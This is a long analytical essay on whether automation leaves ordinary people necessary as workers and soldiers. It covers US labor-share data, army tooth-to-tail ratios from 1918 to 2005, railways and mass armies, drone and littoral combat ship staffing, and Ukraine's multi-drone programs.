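Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office jobs. Since then, most of it has been in well-paid professional jobs and, to a lesser extent, low-paid services. New professional jobs made up for the decline in new middle-paid work for people with college degrees, while the replacements for people without degrees were mostly low-paid jobs in health and personal services.

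Workers in new jobs are also younger and better educated than others in the same occupation. In 2011–2023, people with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than high school graduates of the same age, sex and race who worked in the same occupation, industry and county. The age gap was smaller, with workers aged 55 to 64 only 0.8 points less likely than those under 30 to be in new work. City dwellers and white workers were also more likely to hold new jobs. In 1950, when only 7.2 percent of all workers held a new job, Black workers were 2.7 points less likely to do so than white workers of similar age and education. This gap predates the layoffs that Boggs wrote about, which suggests that Black workers were already getting fewer of the new jobs.

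People in new jobs earn more. The raw gap in 2011–2023 was about 16 percent, but most of it reflects the kinds of occupation where new jobs appear. Among similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, the gap was 1.8 percent, or about $1,100 a year on a salary of $60,000. It was larger for recent job titles, and largest for those Autor and colleagues linked to new technology. The figures below are in log points, which are close to percentages, and compare people in new jobs with similar people in jobs that existed by 1970.

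| Titles introduced | All new work | Linked to technology | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because few people yet know how to do it, and that the advantage fades as others learn. However, all the wages in the table come from the same years, so it compares old titles with recent ones and doesn't follow any title as it ages. The jobs of the 1970s may never have paid especially well. The economists point out that the pattern is the same for jobs linked to technology and for other jobs, which is easier to explain if the premium fades, so that explanation seems likelier.

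Researchers followed about 1.8 million people from 1940 to 1950. Of those in new work in 1940, 19 percent were in new work ten years later, compared with 7 percent of those in older jobs. Those who started in new work also earned about 1 percent more in 1950 than similar people, whether or not they were still in new work. Some of that may reflect who they were rather than what they had learned.

The wage premium is the closest these data come to measuring leverage, but it is a weak measure. It shows that employers will pay a little extra for a scarce skill. If the premium fades because other people learn the skill, the holders of a new role become easier to replace, like the tank mechanics once the army school has trained more of them. The figures don't show whether anyone in the new jobs joined a union, went on strike or won anything from a government. Only about a third of the people in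 new work in 2011–2023, or 6 percent of all workers, had titles linked to technology. That figure leaves out some workers whom machines require, such as an electrician who keeps a robot running but has an old job title, but it is still a small base for a theory about most of the population.

### The labor share up to 2026

Workers are getting a smaller share of what the economy produces, as would be expected if new work has stopped making up for automation. MIT's *What makes new work different from more work?*, a summary of the 2026 study, reports that the American labor share has fallen 10 percent, or about 6 percentage points, since the early 2000s. It has continued to fall, reaching 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). An earlier Bureau release gave 53.8 percent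 for the last quarter of 2025, then the record low. The Bureau has since revised its data on output and pay, so the 0.8-point drop between the two releases is only approximate.

The series covers nonfarm businesses, which produce about three quarters of GDP. It leaves out the government and nonprofit organizations, so it is not directly comparable with the 60 percent that Kulveit and colleagues give for the whole economy. It also does not show what caused the fall. Acemoglu and Restrepo's calculation stops in 2017, and the later decline could reflect automation, weaker bargaining power, higher profit margins or a mixture of these.

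In the year to the third quarter of 2026, output rose 2.3 percent and hours worked rose 0.2 percent. Businesses were using slightly more labor than a year earlier, so these figures don't show them managing without people. Output per hour grew 2.1 percent, while hourly pay grew 1.0 percent after inflation, so businesses paid out a smaller share of their output for labor.

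## Army records: who was needed after mechanization

Governments depend on soldiers more directly than on most workers, so army records are a good place to look for dependence that wage and census data can't show. These records also make it possible to test Fuller and de Gaulle's forecast of small professional tank armies. If new roles explain why mass armies survived, mechanized armies should have needed far more people behind the front than earlier armies did, and those people should account for much of the mechanized armies' size.

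The best records of who armies needed after mechanization are American. In *The Other End of the Spear*, McGrath (2007) calculated the ratio of combat troops to support troops, known as the tooth-to-tail ratio, for the US Army's major deployments from the First World War to Iraq.

### Sorting soldiers by their work

McGrath, a historian at the Army's Combat Studies Institute, used lists of the units in each theater of war and the official tables of how many people each kind of unit should have. He put every company into one of four groups by its main job. Combat troops include infantry, tank crews, gunners and combat engineers. Logistical troops provide supplies, transport, repairs and medical care. Headquarters troops are the staffs of battalions and larger units, most signals and intelligence units, and the bands. Life support troops run bases and build their infrastructure. He split battalions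 and larger units into their parts, so the mechanics and staff officers of a tank battalion don't count as combat troops.

Troops are classified by the work they do, whatever their unit is called. In Iraq, for example, military police who escorted convoys count as combat troops, while those who guarded American prisoners do not. Commanders short of cooks or guards often use riflemen but leave them listed as riflemen, so the real noncombat share is probably somewhat larger than the lists show.

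### Fighters and supporters, 1918 to 2005

Combat troops made up 53 percent of American soldiers in France in November 1918 and 39 percent of the American army in Europe in April 1945. This is the largest shift in McGrath's series, and he attributes it to motorization. By January 2005 the share in Iraq had fallen to 25 percent, counting civilian contractors and the supply base in Kuwait. The table gives these shares as numbers of people.

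| | France, 1918 | Europe, 1945 | Iraq and Kuwait, 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fighters per 100,000 | 52,700 | 38,400 | 25,300 |
| Logistics and life support per 100,000 | 39,000 | 45,400 | 56,800 |
| Headquarters per 100,000 | 8,200 | 16,200 | 17,900 |
| Supporters per 100 fighters | 90 | 160 | 295 |
| All fighters | 984,000 | 828,000 | 56,000 |
| All supporters | 882,000 | 1,328,000 | 167,000 |
| Whole force | 1,866,000 | 2,157,000 | 223,000 |

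(For 1918 McGrath's appendix prints 782,262 logistical troops, which would make the groups add up to more than the whole force. The table uses 728,263, which fits both the total and the 39 percent he gives for logistics.)

Between 1918 and 1945 the number of fighters fell by about 156,000 while the number of supporters rose by about 446,000. So claim A, that machines created new roles for people, looks right for this period. From 1945 to 2005 the share of supporters kept growing, but the number needed to support the army in one theater fell by 87 percent, from 1.3 million to 167,000. More than a third of the supporters in 2005 were civilians. Iraq was a much smaller war than the one against Germany, so the drop doesn't measure what technology alone did. But the whole active Army also shrank, from about six million soldiers in 1945 to fewer than half a million in 2005.

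The support troops of 1945 were also not mainly mechanics and drivers. Of the 446,000 extra support troops, about 251,000 were in logistics and life support and 196,000 in headquarters. Logistics rose only from 39 to 45 percent of the force, while headquarters doubled from 8 to 16 percent. McGrath finds it ironic that motorization affected logistics the least.

One reason may be that trucks replaced horses. In 1918 the army moved much of its food and ammunition by wagon, which required drivers, grooms, farriers and a great deal of hay. A truck driver in 1945 often did work that a wagon driver had done before, so the truck replaced an old dependency as well as creating a new one.

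The two American armies also arrived in different circumstances. The army of 1918 landed in a country where the ports and railways were working and allies held the front. The army of 1944 had to land on defended beaches and bring much of what it needed with it, so it would have needed a larger share of support troops even without its trucks.

Another problem with the 1918 figure is that McGrath counted 241,613 engineers outside the divisions as combat troops, although he says in a note that at least some belong in logistics because they maintained railways. If half were logistical troops, logistics already made up 45.5 percent of the force in 1918, the same as in 1945. If all were, the combat share in 1918 was about 40 percent and barely changed over the next 27 years. The largest shift in the series could therefore be anywhere from 14 points to almost nothing. The growth of headquarters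 doesn't depend on how one counts the engineers.

### Where the headquarters came from

Much of that growth followed from the ideas of Lieutenant General Lesley McNair, who was in charge of building the Army's ground forces. He wanted lean divisions containing only what they needed for most operations. They would borrow extra artillery, anti-aircraft guns and tank destroyers from a pool when needed. His system broke up most regiments outside the infantry into separate battalions, and because each might have to operate alone, each got its own sizable staff and supply section. The pooled battalions then needed further headquarters to oversee them.

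By 1945 the army in Europe had 725 separate battalions and 234 headquarters controlling pooled units. Their staffs totaled 145,359 people, 42 percent of all headquarters troops in the theater. Without them, headquarters would have been about 9.5 percent of the force, close to the 1918 level, although the old regiments would have needed some of these staffs too. Most of the pooled units operated heavy weapons, so machines partly explain the large staffs. But a different general could have used the same weapons with fewer staff, and later generals did cut back. Headquarters reached 38 percent of the American army in West Germany in 1974. That year Congress ordered the Army to remove 12,175 noncombat positions in Europe or replace them with combat ones, and by the Gulf War in 1991 the headquarters share had fallen to 28 percent.

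A comparison of divisions isolates the effect of tanks better than the theater totals do. In 1945 an American infantry division had 200 logistical troops for every 1,000 fighters, and an armored division had 360. The explanation depends on new human roles like these, and the increase is fairly large. But the theater had only 15 armored divisions, with about 160,000 people. De Gaulle had asked for an armored force of 100,000, and the Americans had something like it in Europe, along with two million other people.

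### The role that ran short

In late 1944 the U.S. Army was short of riflemen. Infantry casualties were higher than planners had expected, and the pool of trained replacements ran out. The Army had decided to raise only 89 divisions for the whole war, partly to keep enough workers in the factories and partly to leave men for the air and supply forces. That left no spare divisions to break up, so the Army took men from its support units. The supply command in Europe asked for volunteers and then gave each of its units a quota of men to hand over. In January 1945 nearly every enlisted man in a noncombat unit became eligible for transfer to the infantry.

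This episode counts against the idea that new roles kept ordinary people necessary in that war, because the Army took people out of the newer roles to fill the oldest one, infantry. It also shows how little leverage a particular job gave a soldier. The Army could move a clerk or a truck mechanic into a rifle company within weeks, and his old unit carried on without him.

Mass armies also survived because most armies could not get enough machines. By McGrath's comparison, an ordinary American infantry division had about as many vehicles as one of Germany's armored infantry divisions. Germany raised more than 200 divisions during the war, and only 13 were armored infantry. Most of its soldiers walked, and horses pulled much of their equipment. For the German army at least, the tank forecast failed more because there were so few tanks than because tanks needed so many people.

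### The army Fuller and de Gaulle wanted

After 1945, combat troops usually made up about a third of an American force abroad, if the force includes the bases that supplied it from nearby countries. They were 33 percent in Korea and 35 percent in Vietnam. McGrath went through the units that were in Vietnam in April 1968 and found fewer than two supporters for every fighter, although politicians and veterans often spoke of ten.

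The force that most resembled the interwar forecasts was the one the United States sent to the Persian Gulf in 1990 and 1991. This volunteer force relied heavily on tanks and helicopters, and it defeated a large conscript army after a hundred hours of ground fighting. It had 99,781 combat troops, almost exactly the number de Gaulle had asked for, and about 233,000 people in support roles. Even together, they were only about a tenth of one percent of the American population.

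Machines needed more and more supplies, but the number of people handling those supplies did not grow in proportion. The M1, the main American tank in the 1991 Gulf War, used three times as much fuel as its predecessor, and the minimum stock of spare parts rose by a fifth between 1970 and 1991. Over the same years, the share of troops working in logistics rose by only about five percentage points. Bigger trucks and better handling equipment presumably did much of the extra work.

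The 25 percent figure for Iraq depends on including the base in Kuwait and the contractors. Counting only the soldiers inside Iraq, McGrath found that 40 percent were combat troops, about the same as in 1945. For Korea, he also counted a nearby base in Japan, but for Vietnam he left out the tens of thousands of civilians whom American contractors employed there. Including them would have lowered the combat share for Vietnam and made the later fall look smaller.

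### Railways and the rise of the mass army

*Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) offers a different explanation of why armies grew so large, in which the people who look after machines hardly matter. It uses data on the size of the armed forces of thirteen great powers from 1600 to 2000. The wartime average was about 95,000 people in the seventeenth century, 180,000 in the eighteenth, 480,000 in the nineteenth and 2.8 million in the twentieth. As a share of population, the average stayed below 2 percent for three centuries and then doubled to 3.4 percent.

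In their account, food limited the size of armies. Soldiers could walk to war, but unless someone carried their supplies, they had to live off the land, and an army of a million would soon have eaten everything within reach. Railways removed this limit. France was the first to make major use of them in war, in its Italian campaign of 1859, and the telegraph made it possible to command the larger armies that followed.

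Onorato and colleagues compared the size of each country's wartime forces before and after three dates. After 1859, forces were on average about 2 million larger. They found no measurable change after 1789, the date the usual account would pick because the French Revolution invented "the nation in arms". After 1970, when precise long-range missiles were becoming practical, forces were about 1.2 million smaller. They then replaced the dates with direct measures such as railway length. Each additional 1,000 kilometers of railway was associated with about 44,000 more soldiers, or a little over 30,000 after they allowed for population, income, literacy and democracy.

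One objection is that governments may have built railways because they wanted large armies. Onorato and colleagues respond that governments expecting war tended to take over existing railways and influence their routes, but with few exceptions did not build more track. They also compare the British army with the British navy, which had much less use for trains. Between the Napoleonic Wars and the First World War, the navy grew to about two and a half times its size and the army to about thirteen times. The comparison is suggestive at best because the two services differed in other ways, but it does rule out explanations that would have made both grow alike.

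Onorato and colleagues think that the internal combustion engine, though it changed tactics, mostly added to the railway's effect by making large armies even easier to move and feed. If they are right, the prophets of tank warfare were wrong about how machines would affect the size of armies. Machines raised the number of ordinary people a state could use in war, and most of those people carried rifles. States also raised larger forces when neighboring great powers did, so each had to use this capacity because the others would. Railways needed staff, including some of the American engineers who complicate the count for 1918, but a few hundred thousand railwaymen explain little of the size of armies of many millions.

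The second half of their argument, that remote and precise weapons ended the mass army, has weaker evidence. The link between railways and the size of armies mostly holds when they leave out both world wars, but the link with cruise missiles disappears. They point out that France, for example, fought no war in the late twentieth century that required a mass army. Nuclear weapons may have prevented such wars. In September 2022, Russia had a large stock of precise missiles but still called up about 300,000 reservists because its war in Ukraine had left it short of soldiers. States may need fewer people mainly when they fight smaller wars.

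### Service and equality

The size of an army matters politically if, as Harold James argued, governments have to reward the people who fight for them. Andreski (1954) gave the theory its best-known form in *Military organization and society*. He held that all power ultimately rests on "the ability to compel through the use or the threat of violence", as quoted in Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski*, so those who control military force usually end up at the top of society. He called the share of the population that serves the "military participation ratio". He argued that inequality tends to be smaller where this ratio is high, because more people can claim a reward and a population with arms and training is harder to hold down.

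The idea long predates Andreski. In *Sacrifice, Citizenship, and Democratic Power*, Stokes-Avery quotes Aristotle's remark that Greek states gave more people political rights as their infantry grew stronger.

In Andreski's theory, a soldier who drives a truck counts the same as one who fires a gun, so support roles could have preserved people's standing even as machines reduced the number of fighters. From the first world war to the second, these roles did keep up the share of Americans in uniform, which was about 4 percent at the end of the first war and nearly 9 percent at the end of the second. By 2005 it had fallen to about half of one percent.

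Part of the record supports his view. Onorato and colleagues cite research linking the mass wars of the twentieth century to more progressive taxes and a sharp fall in the share of income going to the rich. In their own data, democracies mobilized about 1.3 percentage points more of their people in wartime, although that could mean that people with rights are more willing to serve. The timing also fits in some countries. Britain had never had universal conscription before 1916, and in 1918 it gave the vote to nearly all men and to many women.

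Other cases fit the pattern badly. Prussia introduced universal conscription in 1813 but had no elected national parliament until 1848. Russia introduced it in 1874, and the tsar did not concede an elected parliament for another three decades. About a million Black Americans served in the Second World War, most of them in segregated support units. President Truman ordered the armed forces to desegregate in 1948, but in much of the South most Black veterans could not vote until the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

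These cases differ in what the political sociologist Yagil Levy calls convertibility, a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into civilian rewards, above all rights. He thinks the military participation ratio is one of five things that affect convertibility. A high ratio can therefore help soldiers claim these rewards, but it doesn't guarantee that the state will grant them.

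### Contractors

Contractors now do much of the work in the new support roles that were supposed to keep citizens necessary. McGrath estimated that 58,000 civilians worked for the American army in Iraq in January 2005, about 30,000 in logistics and 28,000 running the bases. He says estimates varied, but by his figures these civilians made up over a quarter of the combined force in Iraq and Kuwait and more than a third of its support personnel.

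Unlike conscripts, contractors can quit, which ought to give them more leverage. In October 2004 about twenty American reservists in Iraq refused to drive a fuel convoy because they thought their trucks were unsafe. The Army disciplined them, though without a court-martial, and had their company's trucks inspected, whereas civilian drivers with the same concern could resign and go home.

But contractors bargain with an employer, mostly over pay and conditions. If drivers quit, the company hires others, often from countries where the wages look good. Many of the people working for the Army in Iraq were not American citizens and could not vote in American elections. Their deaths drew less attention than soldiers' deaths, and they had no veterans' organizations or benefits. A government that hires contractors needs money and a labor market, but it does not have to ask its own population to serve.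 To put 58,000 more soldiers in Iraq, the United States would have had to send the equivalent of an eighth of its active Army, then replace them when their tours ended.

States relied on foreign soldiers long before they had machines to maintain. In 1632 the forces under Swedish command equaled 19 percent of Sweden's population, by far the highest rate that Onorato and colleagues found before the twentieth century. But many of those soldiers were foreigners, which inflates the figure. In several important battles toward the end of the Thirty Years War, foreigners made up more than four fifths of Sweden's troops. About half of the Dutch army was foreign then too. These small countries had good access to money, so they could fight on the scale of large ones without taking everyone off the farms. Andreski's ratio works as he intended only if the soldiers come from the society they might make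 demands on.

Armies that use contractors still need soldiers, partly to protect the contractors. In Iraq in 2005, two combat brigades spent nearly all their time guarding the large bases and the convoys between them.

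## Staffing studies of drones and lightly crewed ships

Staffing studies show a machine's effect on staffing more directly than army totals do, because they count the people who work with a single machine. Army totals also reflect geography, strategy and the habits of generals. The best-documented cases are large American surveillance drones and a small American warship called the littoral combat ship, both of which planners hoped would save labor.

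### Who keeps one drone in the air

The US Air Force organizes its drone operations into patrols, each of which uses four aircraft to keep one over a target area day and night. A patrol of Predators or Reapers, the propeller-driven drones that the Air Force flew over Iraq and Afghanistan, took about 170 people. Published figures for a patrol of Global Hawks, which are larger jets that fly much higher, range from about 260 to 300 people.

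*Rethinking the Role of Remotely Crewed Systems in the Future Force*, a 2021 brief from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the aircrew of a Predator or Reaper patrol. Ten pilots and ten sensor operators, who aim the cameras, work in shifts at a base in the United States. The pilots split the week's 168 hours, so each spends about 17 at the controls. Training, briefings, rest and leave take up much of the remaining time.

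Another three pilots and three sensor operators work at the runway overseas, where they control the drone by hand during takeoff and landing. A signal takes more than half a second to travel by satellite from a ground station to the drone and back, which is too slow for a landing. One pilot and one sensor operator stand by at the runway throughout each mission, so at any moment four people are on duty to fly one aircraft.

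Most of the other staff repair the aircraft or study what it records. The fullest breakdown is in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems*, a July 2012 report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. Time's *Manning Unmanned Systems* gives the report's figures by role, and the table compares them with the totals above.

| Role | Predator patrol | Global Hawk patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainers | 76 | 108 |
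| Analysts of video and other data | 52 | 96 |
| Everyone else, including pilots and sensor operators | about 42 | about 96 |
| Total | about 170 | about 300 |

Pilots and sensor operators were under 15 percent of the total for both aircraft. The figures in the Global Hawk column are less certain. In *Apples and Oranges*, an article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, an Air Force spokesman gave a total of about 260, including some 160 imagery analysts. That leaves 100 people for everything else, fewer than the Board's count of maintainers alone, so the two counts must include different groups of people.

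The Board blamed the large numbers of staff partly on haste. The Air Force had expected to fly about 20 patrols, but commanders came to want 85. The drones it rushed to war were demonstration models, and their designers had given little thought to which jobs a computer could do. When the drones coped badly with new uses, the usual response was to add people. The Predator's video led to a 30 percent increase in analysts, although only 5 percent of the data reached soldiers on foot.

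Some of the roles were also unnecessary. The Army's version of the Predator took off and landed automatically, while the Air Force, which had modeled its drone units on its manned squadrons, still used pilots for both. The Board thought that automatic takeoff and landing could save 30 percent of the Predator's operating costs. The Air Force had come to depend on the six people at the runway, but existing technology could already have replaced them.

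### Do unmanned aircraft need more people than manned ones?

Officers and journalists have often joked that nothing takes as many people as an unmanned aircraft. In 2018, Lieutenant General Steven Kwast, then head of Air Force training, said that flying one drone takes 10 people, while a manned squadron has a ratio of 1.5 to 1 (*AETC Working to Reduce Number of Airmen Required to Fly RPAs*, Air & Space Forces Magazine).

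The 10 people keep one drone in the air all year, while the 1.5 is the usual count of crews for each aircraft a squadron owns. Most of those aircraft are on the ground at any given moment. If each manned aircraft flies 600 hours a year, the middle of the range for manned surveillance aircraft, then 1.5 crews per aircraft means each crew flies 400 hours. At that rate, keeping one aircraft up for all 8,760 hours of the year would take about 22 crews. The drone needs 10 people, or 13 with those at the runway.

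The difference is smaller when the whole staff per aircraft is counted. CSIS found that the Air Force spent about as much on personnel for each Predator as for each F-16 fighter, and about as much for each Reaper as for each F-22. Manned surveillance aircraft such as the E-3 cost far more, partly because they carry large crews. By this measure, a drone needs about as many people as a fighter and fewer than manned aircraft that do similar work.

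Drones compare even better when staffing is measured per flying hour. At their peak, Reapers flew almost 1,500 hours a year each and Global Hawks nearly 1,000, compared with 400 to 800 for most manned surveillance aircraft. If a Reaper and a manned aircraft each had a staff of 60, the Reaper would need 40 people for every 1,000 flying hours and the manned aircraft, at 600 hours a year, would need 100. But part of this difference comes from how heavily the military used its drones. The manned MC-12, a small propeller aircraft, also flew more than 1,500 hours a year for a few years during the wars.

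General Atomics, which makes the Predator and Reaper, helped pay for the CSIS brief. An independent Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report, *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems*, also found that drones flew about twice as many hours a year as manned surveillance aircraft. It compared the Global Hawk drone with the P-8, a manned US Navy patrol aircraft. Acquisition Talk's *CBO compares cost of UAS and manned ISR aircraft* (2021) quotes recurring costs of about $18,700 an hour for the Global Hawk and a projected $29,900 for the P-8.

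The Global Hawk's recurring costs are 38 percent lower than the P-8's, but the gap shrinks to 17 percent once the purchase price is included. A Global Hawk was cheaper to buy, at $239 million against $307 million, but the Congressional Budget Office expected it to have a shorter life. Between 1994 and 2019 the Air Force lost Global Hawks at a rate of 23 per million flying hours, and the Navy had not lost a P-8. These costs don't directly measure staffing, since recurring costs also cover things like fuel and parts. But part of the price of a replacement aircraft pays factory workers, who are left out of any count of the people needed for a patrol.

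A comparison of staff per area watched must include the flight to the target and back. Suppose the target is two hours from the airfield. A drone that stays up for 16 hours spends 12 of them over the target, so two flights cover a day and use 32 flying hours. A manned aircraft that stays up for 10 hours spends 6 over the target, so covering a day takes four flights and 40 flying hours. The manned aircraft flies 25 percent more hours and needs 2.5 times as many people per flying hour, so it needs about three times the staff.

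| What the comparison counts | Result |
|---|---|
| Pilots per drone in the air against crews per manned aircraft owned | Drone needs almost 7 times as many |
| Personnel cost per aircraft | Drone about equal to a fighter, well below manned surveillance aircraft |
| Staff per flying hour (worked example) | Manned aircraft needs 2.5 times as many |
| Staff per area watched day and night (worked example) | Manned aircraft needs about 3 times as many |

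These comparisons leave out the analysts. CSIS argues that analysts belong to the mission rather than the aircraft, because the same cameras on a manned aircraft would need the same people to watch the video. That is fair when comparing two aircraft, but the area each can survey also matters. A Global Hawk patrol has more staff than a Predator patrol but surveys far more ground, so it probably needs fewer people per square kilometer.

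The slogan is therefore wrong per unit of work, but the Air Force still ended up with more people in aerial surveillance because it did so much more of it. By 2015 the Global Hawks were flying more than 32,000 hours a year, while the manned U-2, whose work they might have taken over, flew about as much as before. Predators and Reapers flew 385,000 hours in 2017, roughly six times as much as the Air Force's manned surveillance aircraft combined. CSIS concludes that drones met demand that manned aircraft could not have met. Claim A, that machines created new roles, holds here because commanders wanted more surveillance, and it would stop holding if they had enough.

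The number of people involved is also small. If the Air Force had staffed all 85 patrols with 170 people each, it would have needed about 14,500, equal to around 4 percent of its active force at the time.

### What drone crews could bargain for

Drone crews had some leverage. *Unmanned Aerial Systems*, a 2020 report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, found that the Air Force had been short of drone crews since 2016. By September 2019, 20 percent of pilot jobs and 28 percent of sensor operator jobs were vacant. Crew members could not strike, but they could leave when their term ended, and officials worried that sensor operators would take better-paid private jobs. The Air Force offered them extra money to stay, and in 2017 it approved a policy to give crews regular time away from combat.

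By May 2024, Air Force officials told GAO that they had enough people because so many were staying. The drone crews had gained better pay and more rest, as skilled workers in short supply usually do, but they had no more say in government than anyone else.

The Air Force made drone pilots easier to replace in 2010, when it set up a separate training course for them that by some estimates cost 95 percent less than ordinary pilot training. *Staffing for Unmanned Aircraft Systems (UAS) Operations* (Norton 2016), a study for the Pentagon, proposed that civilian government employees launch, land and ferry the drones so that uniformed crews could concentrate on combat. Using civilians for launch and landing alone would have saved about $26 million over the Pentagon's five-year budget plan.

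### A warship with forty sailors

The Navy designed the littoral combat ship to operate with a very small crew. It expected large savings because operations and support traditionally account for about 70 percent of a ship's lifetime cost. It planned a core crew of 40 to run the ship and another 15 to 20 sailors to handle the equipment for its current mission, such as hunting mines or submarines. GAO counted another 23 for the aircraft on board. A frigate had a crew of about 170 and a destroyer about 250.

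The first real test came in 2013, when the USS Freedom went to Singapore for ten months. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2014) reports that before departure the Navy raised the core crew from 40 to 50, the most the ship had beds for without major redesign, and added three junior officers. The crew still averaged about six hours of sleep a day, against a Navy standard of eight, no better than in earlier studies of 40-person crews. Sailors from the mission crew stood watches and repaired engines for the core crew. They could do this because the Freedom carried the mission crew for fighting small boats, which included engineers. The mission crew for hunting submarines had no engineers who could help.

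Private contractors made up the rest of the shortfall. The Navy had designed the ship so that contractors would do most of the routine maintenance, some flying out to meet it in port. Up to six also sailed on the Freedom on its way to Singapore, and at least two were aboard at any time. Sailors in the engineering department told GAO that the ship would not have gotten under way without the contractors.

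The Navy reorganized the crews after a 2016 review, which followed engine failures on two other ships. GAO's *Littoral Combat Ship* (2022) reports that the Navy merged the core and mission crews into one of about 70 sailors and gave each ship two crews, which take turns every four or five months. Under the original plan, three crews shared two ships. Each ship now needs about 140 sailors, not counting those for its aircraft, which is slightly fewer than the 170 on a frigate with a single crew. But two crews let a ship spend more of the year deployed, so the new ship compares better when staffing is measured per day at sea, as drones did per flying hour.

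Much of the labor for the littoral combat ship had moved to shore. Between 2009 and 2019, the Navy spent $2.5 billion on running the ships, excluding their mission equipment, and $1.5 billion of that went to maintenance. Nobody seems to have published a count of the contractors, so cost is the best available guide to whether the ship saved labor overall. In 2014, GAO estimated that its yearly cost was close to that of other surface ships, including some with larger crews, and might exceed it. The Pentagon objected that the figures for different kinds of ship were not comparable. The Navy's estimate for running 35 littoral combat ships rose from $38 billion in 2011 to more than $60 billion in 2018.

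By 2021 the Navy wanted to take maintenance back from contractors. Its chief, Admiral Michael Gilday, told Defense News (2021) that it was moving to a "sailor-centric maintenance model". Officials estimated that Navy teams could take over 95 percent of the contractors' routine and intermediate maintenance. But manufacturers owned the technical data for the engines, radar, steering and other systems, and the Navy had not bought access to all of it. This new dependency gave the manufacturers leverage. Sailors had also gained the job of escorting contractors around the ship, for security and safety, while the contractors changed batteries and cleaned filters.

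### What automation leaves for people to do

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives the classic explanation of why automated systems still need people. Bainbridge, a psychologist, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar industries, where a computer controls the process and a person takes over when something goes wrong. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The remaining tasks tend to be the hard ones, and the operator now gets less practice for them.

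Suppose an operator used to correct 200 disturbances a year by hand, and a new controller now handles 190 of them. The remaining ten are those the designer could not anticipate. The operator gets a twentieth of the practice and has no easy cases to learn from. Bainbridge thought the first generation of automated plants managed because their operators had previously run plants by hand, and that later generations of operators would lack those skills.

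Watching the machine between emergencies is no easier. Experiments on attention had shown that even a motivated person can't stay alert for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can detect them instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if the computer makes better decisions than the operator, the operator can hardly check them. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most spending on training. Strauch, in a later article also titled *Ironies of Automation*, judged these problems still unresolved.

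The littoral combat ship fits this account well. Its crew is so small that each sailor has to master several jobs, and training one can take about two years. When a sailor leaves unexpectedly, the Navy struggles to find a qualified replacement. These sailors ought to have more leverage than the tank mechanics of the first section, whom an army school could replace in months. Bainbridge also noticed that workers whose jobs had shrunk to monitoring insisted on keeping their high pay as the last sign of their old status.

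But the argument implies a need for only a few highly trained people, so it gives little support to the idea that automation keeps most of the population necessary. It may also stop holding over time. Bainbridge thought people would always have a substantial part in automated systems, because automating some tasks costs more than the product is worth or because the public would not accept a dangerous plant with nobody in it. Costs can fall, and governments don't always consult the public, especially in war.

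### Ukraine's machines and missing soldiers

The interwar forecasters expected machines to make mass armies unnecessary, but in Ukraine the shortage of soldiers came first. In *'We don't have infantry'* (February 2026), Livingstone reported that front-line units were often at only 50 to 60 percent of full strength, and some were at 30 percent. In some sectors, at most 12 fighters held 5 to 10 kilometers of front. Drones, ground robots, sensors and minefields did much of the work that infantry used to do, with what Livingstone calls "skeleton crews" controlling them.

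Ukraine's defense minister said in January 2026 that about 200,000 soldiers were absent without leave and about 2 million men were evading mobilization. Such refusal had already won a concession in 2025, when the government offered volunteers aged 18 to 24 a package worth a million hryvnias, about $24,000, instead of drafting them. It also gave the government a strong reason to automate, as expensive labor does for innovators in Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. Withholding service can therefore bring concessions in the short run but make the people who withhold it less necessary later.

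Several Ukrainian programs aim to let each operator control more drones. *One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) describes a unit called Lasar's Group that puts five bomber drones under one pilot to save manpower. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes a system in which an operator marks an area on a map and software plans routes for a group of cargo drones. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS, which makes them harder to jam. The operator switches between them on one screen and takes manual control only in the last minutes of the flight.

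The ministry, which was promoting the technology, reports that one assault battalion doubled its cargo deliveries within a month of adopting the system. It does not give the number of operators before and after, so the figure doesn't show how much labor each delivery took. Such systems are often described loosely, and Militarnyi's *Drone Swarms* (2026) calls "swarm" one of the most overused words of the war.

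Software is also taking over some coordination work. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one person assign targets to many drone crews from a tablet, without using the radio. The crews remain, but passing information between them takes fewer people. Headquarters staff was the fastest-growing group in the American army between 1918 and 1945, so such software could affect army size if it spreads.

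Other changes keep pilots necessary. Fiber-optic drones trail a thin cable behind them, so the enemy has no radio signal to jam. According to *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026), they made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used in September 2026, up from about a fifth. Each one usually needs its own pilot at the other end of the cable. Autonomy also counters jamming and lets one person handle several drones, but the National Guard used it far less than cable.

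Drone pilots are also targets. Russia has set up specialist units, the best known called Rubikon, that hunt Ukrainian drone crews and their supply vehicles. Neither army publishes its losses by job, so outsiders can't tell how the risk compares with the infantry's. Armies have a reason to automate even where pilots are plentiful, because an operator who can work from farther away, or fly five drones from one shelter, gives the enemy fewer people to find.

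### Which jobs go first

The number of operators per drone is falling in Ukraine's newest systems. In 2012, the Defense Science Board described small military drones that often took two people, one to fly and one to watch the video. One pilot for five bombers is a tenth as many operators per drone, although the aircraft are different. The older American figures are less clear. Kwast said the number of people needed to fly a Predator had dropped from 13 to 10. But CSIS gives both numbers for the same patrol, 10 at the home base and 13 including those at the runway, so some or all of the drop may come from different ways of counting.

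One-to-many control can reduce staffing only so far because operators are a small part of the staff. If each crew in the United States flew five aircraft instead of one, the American patrol of 170 people would need 4 people there instead of 20. Automatic takeoff and landing would remove the 6 at the runway. Together, these changes would eliminate almost all the pilots and sensor operators but reduce the total only from 170 to 148, or 13 percent. Halving the staff would also require machines to do much of the maintenance and analysis.

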